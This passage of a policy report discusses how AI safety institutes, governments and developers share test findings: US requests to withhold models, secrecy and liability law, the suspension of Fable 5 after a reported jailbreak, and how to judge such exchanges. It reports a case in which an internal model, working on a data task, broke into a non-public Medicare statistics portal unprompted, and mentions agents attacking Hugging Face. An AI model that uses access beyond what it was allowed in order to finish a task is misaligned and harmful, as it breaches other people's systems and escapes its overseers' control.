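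A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in November 2024. Participants promised to share research findings, technical tools, results of domestic evaluations and ways of interpreting tests, but only "as appropriate", as Thurnherr (2025) notes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Much of its public work concerns methods. In a pilot exercise, members used testing software built by Britain (Inspect) and Singapore (Moonshot). In April 2026, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised that Britain would use the institutes' July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

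A meeting of many countries is a poor place to discuss an unreleased model, and Britain has made agreements with individual allies. The table draws on the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Partner | Date | What the two sides plan to share | Named route to security agencies |
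|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | May 2026 | Information on capabilities, research findings, possibly staff | None in the announcement |
| Canada | October 2026 | Information on capabilities and risks, test methods, possibly staff and coordinated tests | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting |
| Norway | November 2026 | Testing practice, knowledge of capabilities and risks | The NCSC and its Norwegian counterpart, NSM, for cyber security |

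Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its channels let Canada receive a classified finding without building a new system. Norway isn't a member, so the Norwegian plan involves the two cyber agencies directly. This is probably the better model for most countries, because the agency that would have to act on a cyber finding is involved from the start. The ministers have so far committed only to exploring the plan.

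### The American request to withhold models

An agreement between institutes is of little use if neither government can guarantee access to a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given any organisation outside the United States access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

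Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month. Either the American review of Astra finished early enough for UK AISI to test the model before release, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

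The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident the testing would continue but said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

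The seventeen days matter because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 22 September. If the reports are right, any British finding about those models would have come after their public release. UK AISI could have used ordinary accounts, but only with the safeguards on.

The institute can fall back on testing open-weight models, which US officials cannot withhold once they are on the internet, although warnings based on such models would come later. In a 2025 letter (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*), the technology secretary instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

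### Whether allies may read the American framework

The Trump administration finished its framework for early access in August but has not published it, and does not appear to have said whether allied governments may read it. The June order gives American agencies up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. If a developer submitted a model 35 days before release, the Americans used all 30 days, and Britain had to wait until they finished, UK AISI would have to test the model and the NCSC would then have to write its warning, all within five days. Without the framework, British officials can't tell whether to plan for five days or thirty.

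They also need to know what the classified threshold means. If the Americans tell the NCSC that a model is covered, the NCSC still won't know whether the model can break into a power station or only a poorly defended office. If a model isn't covered, the NCSC can't tell whether it tested below the threshold or its developer never submitted it.

The NCSC may learn of an American test result before UK AISI does. It is part of GCHQ, which has shared intelligence with the NSA for decades through secure channels that don't depend on the institutes. That would help with cyber threats, but the information might not reach British chemists and biologists, and UK AISI could spend scarce days repeating a test whose result GCHQ already had. Britain could fairly ask the United States for the threshold, the expected waiting time and the name of an office to call. The Americans could send all three through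 classified channels without publishing the framework.

### What the two institutes should share with the network

Thurnherr proposes a way to decide which information Britain and the United States should share with the whole network. She sorts information into three groups based on whether it includes a company's sensitive research and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security.

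| Group | Information | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, research plans | Other institutes grow faster and duplicate less work | Low |
| | Standards for testing and for estimating risk | Better tests, more agreement about risks | Low |
| | Testing software | Other institutes can contribute sooner | Low |
| | Definitions of an AI incident | An international reporting system becomes easier to set up | Low |
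| Decide case by case | Unfinished research | Less duplication, more trust | It may help someone build more capable models |
| | Risk estimates and forecasts | Shared foresight | They may give a malicious actor a reason to break in and use a model |
| | Detailed test methods | More institutes can run the tests | Attackers could use them to draw out the same capabilities |
| | Test results, after the model's release | More trust and agreement about what models can do | The developer may object |
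| Withhold for now | Reports of cyberattacks on developers | Others can prepare for misuse of a stolen model | They expose weaknesses that thieves could use |
| | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, trade secrets | Not spelled out | Competitors gain, and developers may stop cooperating |

The institutes themselves benefit from sharing. If they agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Thurnherr also sees drawbacks other than leaks. Preparing material takes staff time, and an institute that has announced a strategy to ten partners may find it hard to change that strategy. If all the institutes adopt the same methods, they may also share the same mistakes. Several national institutes already use Inspect, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, so this last risk has grown.

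For a sector agency abroad, the last row of the table matters most, because test results that arrive after release are no longer an early warning. Thurnherr would allow some of this material to go to trusted allies one at a time. Her categories are deliberately broad, and she recommends splitting them. A full set of scores could show a competitor what an unreleased model is good at. A message that agencies should expect models to master a certain step by March would reveal much less and still let a foreign health ministry start preparing. Because there are so few leading developers, a well-informed reader might guess whose model prompted the message, so the institute should get the developer's consent in its testing agreement.

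Thurnherr assumed that Britain and the United States would both know more than the other members, and warned that this could change. In September 2026, Britain had to wait for American permission like everyone else. Any list of what Britain shares with the network should therefore separate what UK AISI found out itself from what it knows only because an American company or agency told it. British officials can decide what to do with the first kind, but if they pass on the second without permission, they could lose access to the next model.

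### What rivals can share

Some international bodies that need warnings have rival states as members. Russia and China both belong to the OPCW, whose expert group on AI met in Shanghai in June 2025. An institute that briefs a group like this should assume that every member government could learn what it said.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides stood to gain from fewer accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

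The researchers apply similar reasoning to AI safety. Joint work could make models more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let a rival plant a hidden flaw. Given these risks, they find verification and writing shared protocols less difficult than other areas. Verification means confirming a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a data centre contains. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all sides already know. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder, though the researchers don't think governments should avoid them altogether.

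A test for weapons capabilities runs into most of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe, though they do not rank individual tests. Writing the test requires secret knowledge. For example, estimating what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to a country's power grid may require a detailed account of the grid's weak points. The testers also need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use these to improve its own. The score shows anyone trying to build a dangerous model whether they are making progress. If rivals test a model together, each may also need privileged access to the other's systems. Tests of whether a model produces false or biased content raise far fewer of these problems.

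### Giving the OPCW conclusions only

An institute could avoid most of this by telling a mixed body only its conclusions. It might inform the OPCW that general-purpose models now give trained chemists substantial help with planning a synthesis, and that inspectors should pay more attention to automated laboratories. The OPCW could revise its inspections on that basis without seeing the test questions or the models' answers. A state that wanted chemical weapons would learn little from the message, since it has its own chemists.

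One objection is that members won't act on a claim they cannot check. New inspections cost money and inconvenience chemical companies, and a government that distrusts London or Washington could dismiss the finding as an attempt to hold back its industry. Governments also remember being misled in 2003, when the American secretary of state told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Inspectors never found any.

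The objection is strong when members receive only a conclusion about a secret model, but weaker if they can test the claim themselves. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly develop verifiable audits, whose reported results others can confirm. These methods need more work, and a rival that helped write the audit software might hide a flaw that lets it cheat. To reduce that risk, the researchers propose developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

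A simpler option, available now, is for the institute to run harmless chemistry tasks that require similar skills on an open-weight model, then publish the tasks, settings and scores. Chinese, Indian and British laboratories could each repeat the test on their own computers. This resembles the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory using sensors of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the flights could reveal. The results would give sceptical members evidence they could check themselves instead of relying on a foreign government's word, though success on harmless tasks would not prove that a model could help make a weapon.

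If open-weight models trail the best closed ones in chemistry by several months, as they do in cyber security, the evidence that everyone can check would arrive that much later. The OPCW can usually wait, but national agencies can't, so the agencies should get the restricted result first. Governments that find it convincing can start checking the customers of automated laboratories in their own countries without other members' agreement.

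## Legal and organisational obstacles

An agency and an AI institute in the same government may agree on what to share and still be unable to share it, because a law or contract prevents it or because nobody has time to prepare the file. Developers have their own reasons to withhold information, and in June 2026 the American government gave them another by forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

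### Secrecy law

To read a classified file in the United States, an official needs a clearance at the right level, an approved room, and a "need to know", which means a work reason to see that particular file. A clearance often takes months, but an institute usually has only a few weeks to test an AI model. Even a cleared tester can't read a classified threat model unless the agency that holds it agrees that the tester's work requires it.

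The rules for nuclear weapons information are stricter. Most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company could therefore create a nuclear secret by accident if its model worked out a weapon detail that nobody had given it. The answer would arguably be classified as soon as it appeared, and the tester might have no right to read it.

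In 1979 the government used this rule to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though the writer had pieced it together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so the appeal court never ruled on whether the law covers such an article. It is also unclear whether the law covers a developer whose model pieces together similar information.

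NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, avoided the problem by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs, which let uncleared engineers build a safeguard based on secret knowledge. But Axios reported in 2024 that Anthropic did not disclose what tests of its models had found, though it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Another developer that wants the same help needs its own arrangement with NNSA, which has a limited number of people who can do this work.

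Clearance requirements also exclude most foreign researchers. Gekker and colleagues include two remedies among their priorities, giving developers more classified threat intelligence and designing a form of staff vetting specifically for access to sensitive AI capabilities. Such vetting could let a foreign researcher read restricted files, but not classified ones.

### Developers' secrets

An institute can share a result only as far as its agreement with the developer allows. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, and that some leading developers had not signed an agreement. Naming the receiving agencies in each agreement, as suggested earlier, would not help when a developer refuses to sign.

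Once a document reaches the government, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential business information, and a 2019 Supreme Court case made that exemption easier to use. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. The court let the government refuse, because shops normally keep such figures private and the government had assured them it would do the same. An institute should therefore give a developer that assurance in writing before accepting a document. The exemption does not allow the government to withhold anything from Congress.

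Lawsuits are a harder problem. If a developer warns a cyber agency in writing that its model can take over a hospital network, the hospital's lawyers will want that warning as evidence against the developer after an attack. To avoid creating this evidence, the developer might telephone instead, which leaves the agency without a written report to pass on, or it might not test the model for this capability at all.

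Competition law is a further obstacle when several developers are involved. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of an antitrust case, even one they would win, may deter companies from testing each other's models or telling each other about incidents. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on which safety cooperation is legal. An agreement to pause development after a bad test result is probably the legally riskiest kind of cooperation, because competitors who jointly hold back a product look much like a cartel. Reporting to an institute is safer because the companies don't deal with each other, but the institute could recreate the problem by telling one company what another's next model can do.

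Felstead suggests that Congress or the regulators create safe harbours, which are rules that protect specified kinds of cooperation from prosecution. These would remove a legal excuse for companies to stay silent about a weakness, but would not give them a commercial reason to disclose it.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The United States already has a law that addresses many of the legal obstacles to sharing information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). People call the law CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency with the same initials.

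The US cyber information-sharing law was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that expiry date on 23 November, so a company should check what Congress did in December before relying on the law.

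The delay in extending the cyber sharing law comes mostly from disputes unrelated to cyber security. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has put an extension through 2035 into its annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senate Democrats voted in July against starting debate on the defence bill, partly because of military action involving Iran.

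People who depend on the law disagree about how much harm the uncertainty does. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. That possibility matters for AI because most AI sharing arrangements are new.

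Even if the law were renewed permanently, it would cover only part of an exchange. A software flaw found by a model fits the law easily, and a jailbreak arguably does. A test score showing that next month's model can take over a company network fits much less well, and a chemistry result has nothing to do with cyber threats. Daniel believes the present definitions could cover a lot of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. The House bill would add a definition of AI but, as MeriTalk describes it, would still be about cyber threats, so a company with a worrying biology result would need some other protection.

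### Mandates, staff and money

If an office has no basis in statute, the officials above it can change it whenever they choose. The US government renamed its AI institute twice, halted the institute's reports on models, and had its officials answer informally to the White House, all without amending a law. An agency that has spent a year building a relationship with such an office may find that the office's work or reporting lines have changed.

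De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a president can't use an executive order to create a new duty for companies unless an existing law supports it, so developers can lawfully refuse to submit their models for review. The House committee's bill would give the institute a permanent basis, but it still wouldn't require developers to submit their models.

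Sector agencies often lack staff who can judge a model test. The June order told the government's personnel office to expand the routes for cyber specialists to join, but it has no equivalent for chemists or biologists who understand AI. By most counts, CISA, the cyber agency, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and Roll Call reports that the White House has since asked Congress for further deep cuts. Daniel said that CISA had sent out fewer alerts over the past year and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some newly published software flaws. He blamed lower "staffing and dollars" for both. A small water company that relied on those explanations now has to work out for itself which flaws matter, while AI is finding more of them.

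The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, also has an uncertain budget. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for the 2027 financial year. The omission is understandable, because the president ordered its creation in June, some months after budget requests normally go to Congress. But the next regular request will cover the year that starts in October 2027, so until then Gold Eagle must rely on funds that Treasury could spend on something else, unless Congress adds money itself.

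Lending staff is the quickest remedy. Two agency chemists can spend six months at an institute without an act of Congress. But an agency that is losing staff will want those on loan back at once, so the agreement should fix the length of the loan and who pays for it.

### Agencies that want to use what they find

When an intelligence agency discovers a software flaw, it can tell the maker and lose a way into foreign computers, or say nothing and leave its own country's computers exposed. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before it told Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The next month, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, which locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

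The United States decides whether to disclose newly found security flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other members, including the CIA and the Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and Commerce departments. Members with an interest have five working days to agree or object. If they disagree, their experts meet within another seven working days, and if the experts can't agree, a board votes. A member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board weighs the risk to defenders, the value for spying and police work, the effect on companies, and relations with allies. If it keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision at least once a year.

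The government could extend this process to model capabilities. Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model and finds it extremely good at getting past the security software most hospitals use. The present process would cover any particular flaw the model exploits, but probably not the skill itself. The same members could weigh the same interests in a new version, with Commerce representing the AI institute. The Department of Health and Human Services isn't a member, so it would have to join before anyone brought a biology result.

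The annual review would have to be dropped, though. A spy agency may be able to use a secret flaw for years, but open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks. If an agency kept a capability secret, anyone might be able to download a model that has it before the board met again. The secret is therefore less useful to spies than a flaw would be, while defenders need every month of warning. These are reasons to tell at least the defending agencies by default, and to make any agency that wants a delay renew its case every month.

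"Disclosure" would also need a new meaning, since no single company can fix a capability. The board would have to decide separately whether to tell the developer, the defending agencies and the public.

The number of flaws is another difficulty. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws under the process in the 2023 financial year, while OpenAI's ten-day search of the Linux kernel produced 948 working attacks. If government analysts start running similar searches, a board won't be able to debate each result and will need rules for whole classes of flaw.

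Under the charter, agreements with companies can also limit what the government discloses, and an extended process would have the same gap. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into a locked iPhone, then explained that it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details. A confidentiality clause in an early-access agreement could similarly keep a capability out of the process.

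The NSA would run the secretariat for a process that judges the agency's own interests, while also deciding which models count as covered and using those models in its work. Britain's equivalent process, which GCHQ described publicly in 2018, has an oversight committee under the head of the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm. The US could get some of the same effect by moving its secretariat to the national cyber director's office.

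### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describe most of the sequence of events.

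| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have found a way past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order arrives at 5:21 p.m., and users lose access to Fable by about 10 p.m. |
| 23 June | A company challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
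| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access to both models returns |

The order barred every foreign national from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without explaining the concern. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in the letter Commerce relied on a rule against exports for military intelligence use by particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals and did not identify any military use.

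The government's account comes largely from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and reach "operability of a cyber weapon". In this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials called the order a last resort after hours of asking.

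Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit task could write the code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

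Others suspected a grudge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though Anthropic got an order rather than a request.

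Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon's report showed. It named the models it had tested, an outside specialist supported it, and the government published no evidence against it. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from being right, and its tests don't rule out that a more skilled user of the same technique could have got something worse. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can't read CAISI's own account because its reports on models have been halted.

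The order's legal basis is shakier than its effect suggests. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable never sees its code or weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Commerce had earlier written that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it. Rozenshtein finds the authority untested but plausible, since some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already. Because Commerce lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began, the courts may never settle the question.

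The speed of events is the most troubling part for anyone running an exchange. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. American and British officials had helped test the safeguards for weeks. Then Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials, and within a day the model was no longer available. There was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was.

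Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed a system for scoring jailbreaks. It would score each one on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because it would take users little further than existing tools. CAISI could probably have checked that overnight by trying the same prompts on other models.

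### Whether a shutdown makes developers report less

A developer that has seen this happen will consider the cost before it reports anything. Suppose it earns $10 million a day from a model and sees a 5% chance that a report will lead to a 19-day suspension, the length of Anthropic's. The expected cost of reporting is $9.5 million (10 × 19 × 0.05). If a law punishes concealment and the government would discover it half the time, the fine must exceed $19 million to make reporting cheaper than concealment. If the chance of a suspension falls to 0.5%, the fine only has to exceed $1.9 million. Officials who respond predictably can therefore encourage reporting as much as heavy fines do.

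The evidence so far suggests the opposite, at least on paper. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government more cooperation: wider early access, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and participation in the clearinghouse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that the company had also agreed to report any malicious activity to the government, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). One person told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. But a developer under pressure can promise to report everything it finds and then search less thoroughly, and nobody outside the company would notice.

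The finding also came from another company. A firm that wants to delay a competitor now knows that a phone call may be enough, and a developer may hesitate to let partners test its safeguards. There is no evidence that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had such a motive.

The order also harmed cyber defenders, and nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The same article reports that the administration was calling the outside expert who had assessed Amazon's concerns a "radical Democrat". Specialists who expect that treatment may decline to review disputed results, and an exchange depends on such people. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes wider concern among developers and their customers about the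 government's readiness to intervene.

De Mooy's proposals would make officials more predictable. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, as it has long done with encryption strength in export rules, but keep the tests secret. A review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. The developer would get a written explanation and could appeal to another authority. These rules would not have stopped an official determined to use export law in June, but he would have had to explain his decision in writing.

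American aviation goes further by keeping the body that collects reports separate from the one that enforces the rules. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which can't punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. Crimes and accidents are not covered. An AI safety institute that can't block a release is well placed to fill the same role, provided developers believe it won't pass their names to an official who can block one.

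### Voluntary reports and legal duties

Voluntary reporting can start immediately, and companies may share early suspicions that no law would require them to disclose. But a careful company that reports takes risks that less careful competitors avoid. A legal duty applies to all of them, and it remains in force if a company changes its policy or a government's attitude shifts.

Existing duties mostly cover incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, as signed, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the $19 million in the example. The law also requires regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models a company uses internally, which comes closer to a capability signal. The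 European Union's AI Act, as Felstead notes, requires evaluation and reporting from providers of the riskiest general-purpose models. A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. None of these measures would automatically send a chemistry result to a chemical weapons specialist.

A law that only requires developers to report the dangerous capabilities they find can also make things worse, because developers can reduce their legal risk by not testing for them. A better law would require every developer above a certain size to run an agreed set of tests before release and send the institute any result above a fixed level within, say, three days. The institute would have to pass the result to a named agency. Reporting suspicions and near misses could remain voluntary, with protection from lawsuits like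 that in the 2015 act. This law would still not cover foreign developers who never sell in the country, and officials would have to revise the levels about as often as new models appear.

### A store worth robbing

More reporting means that governments hold more sensitive files, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Anthropic has given government testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, the detailed rules on what its models must refuse, and live scores from its filters, which helped the testers find problems quickly. An attacker who stole the same material on five companies would know how to approach all of them.

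CISA already had a break-in of this kind in January 2024, when hackers got into the system where chemical plants had filed their security plans and assessments of their own weak points. They got in through Ivanti Connect Secure, the same product that CISA was telling agencies to fix in October 2026. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it still had to warn the plants that they might have. The files were still in the system even though Congress had let the programme that collected them lapse six months earlier.

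The benefit of splitting a store of information comes from separating material that is dangerous together, such as a model's weaknesses and the attack routes it could help with. Splitting alone does not reduce the expected loss. If one store has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, five stores with the same protection have almost a 10% chance of at least one breach. Each breach would expose only a fifth of the material, which offsets the higher chance of a breach.

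Files are safest if the government never holds them. Developers can keep their models and safeguard designs on their own machines and let testers work there, or use the sealed tests described earlier. The institute would keep the scores, the date and a contact name, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule, as far as public-records rules allow. Deletion makes it harder to re-examine an old result when testers learn from a new threat model that they asked the wrong question, so each developer should have to keep its own records for a few years and produce them on request.

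## Judging whether the exchange works

An exchange takes up staff time and creates files worth stealing, so someone, perhaps an auditor, a legislator's adviser or an official from a member agency, will eventually have to judge whether it is worth having. Meetings are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of whether the participants are sharing what they know. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. OpenAI's security team had by then known for about three weeks that one of the company's AI agents had broken into an Australian government website, but the company didn't tell the government until nine days after the meeting.

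### Six things to count

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to notice | Days between a tester's first record of a result and an agency specialist reading it | Testers can put off recording a result |
| Warnings that led to action | Warnings after which an agency changed a defence, a plan or its threat model | An agency can count changes it was going to make anyway |
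| False alarms | Warnings that a second test contradicted | A very low number may mean that the threshold is too high |
| Missed events | Capabilities and incidents that members first heard about from someone else | Nobody can count events that nobody noticed |
| Flow in both directions | Items from each side that the other side used | Routine bulletins can make a one-way exchange look balanced |
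| Effect on later tests | Tasks that testers added, dropped or rewrote after an agency's answer | Small changes of wording count as much as a new task |

A low number of warnings may only reflect a low number of tests. If one model in five deserves a warning, an institute that tests three models a year would have nothing to report in about half of all years (0.8³ = 0.51), and a year without warnings would not mean that models in general were safe. A rising number is just as ambiguous. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. Attacks may have increased, or the agency may have got better at spotting them. A reviewer should always ask how many models, tasks or reports the staff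 examined.

Averages can hide a long delay in the case that matters. If nine notices take one day each and the tenth takes 60, the mean is 6.9 days and the median is one. The slow notice was probably the difficult one, perhaps because lawyers argued over it, so the reviewer should ask how long the slowest notice took and why.

A warning still counts as used if an agency reads it and sensibly decides to do nothing. The agency should record the decision and the reason, and the reviewer should count unanswered warnings separately. If only actions counted, staff would hold meetings just to have something to report. Having no false alarms would be a bad sign, since early warnings about a new capability are often wrong.

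Missed events are the hardest to count, but comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate. In a hypothetical year, an institute finds 12 new dangerous capabilities, outside researchers find 10, and six are on both lists. The institute caught six of the researchers' ten, so it probably catches about 60% of all dangerous capabilities, which suggests a total of 20 (12 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 16, so about four remain that neither group found. The true number is higher if both groups search in the same obvious places, because the extra overlap inflates the 60% figure.

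Most exchanges will send only a few warnings a year, and with five warnings, a single one changes any percentage by 20 points. The reviewer will learn more by picking three results and finding out who at the agency read each one, what they answered, and which task the testers changed afterwards. If all three results got no further than the same desk, the reviewer has found where the exchange is failing.

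### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI asked the model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

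This incident showed, as a test might have, that an unreleased model could break into a government server unprompted. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the times, in Australian time, from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
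| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 29 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 1.5 |
| 15 September, 5:26 p.m. | ASD hears of the incident | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute hear of it | 4 |

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the date in the United States when the agent got in.

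Detection took 54 days, almost two-thirds of the time before the email. A standing link could have done little to shorten this, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report. The company began reviewing old training runs only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The main remedy is better monitoring, and OpenAI says its current systems would have caught the activity and alerted staff (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). A link might have helped a little after the Hugging Face attack, because an institute could have asked every developer to search its records and told agencies what to look for in their own server logs.

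Notification, the part that a link could have shortened, took 29 days at OpenAI and another nine inside the government. If OpenAI had phoned a named duty officer within 72 hours of recording the incident, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. Until then the flaw stayed open, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

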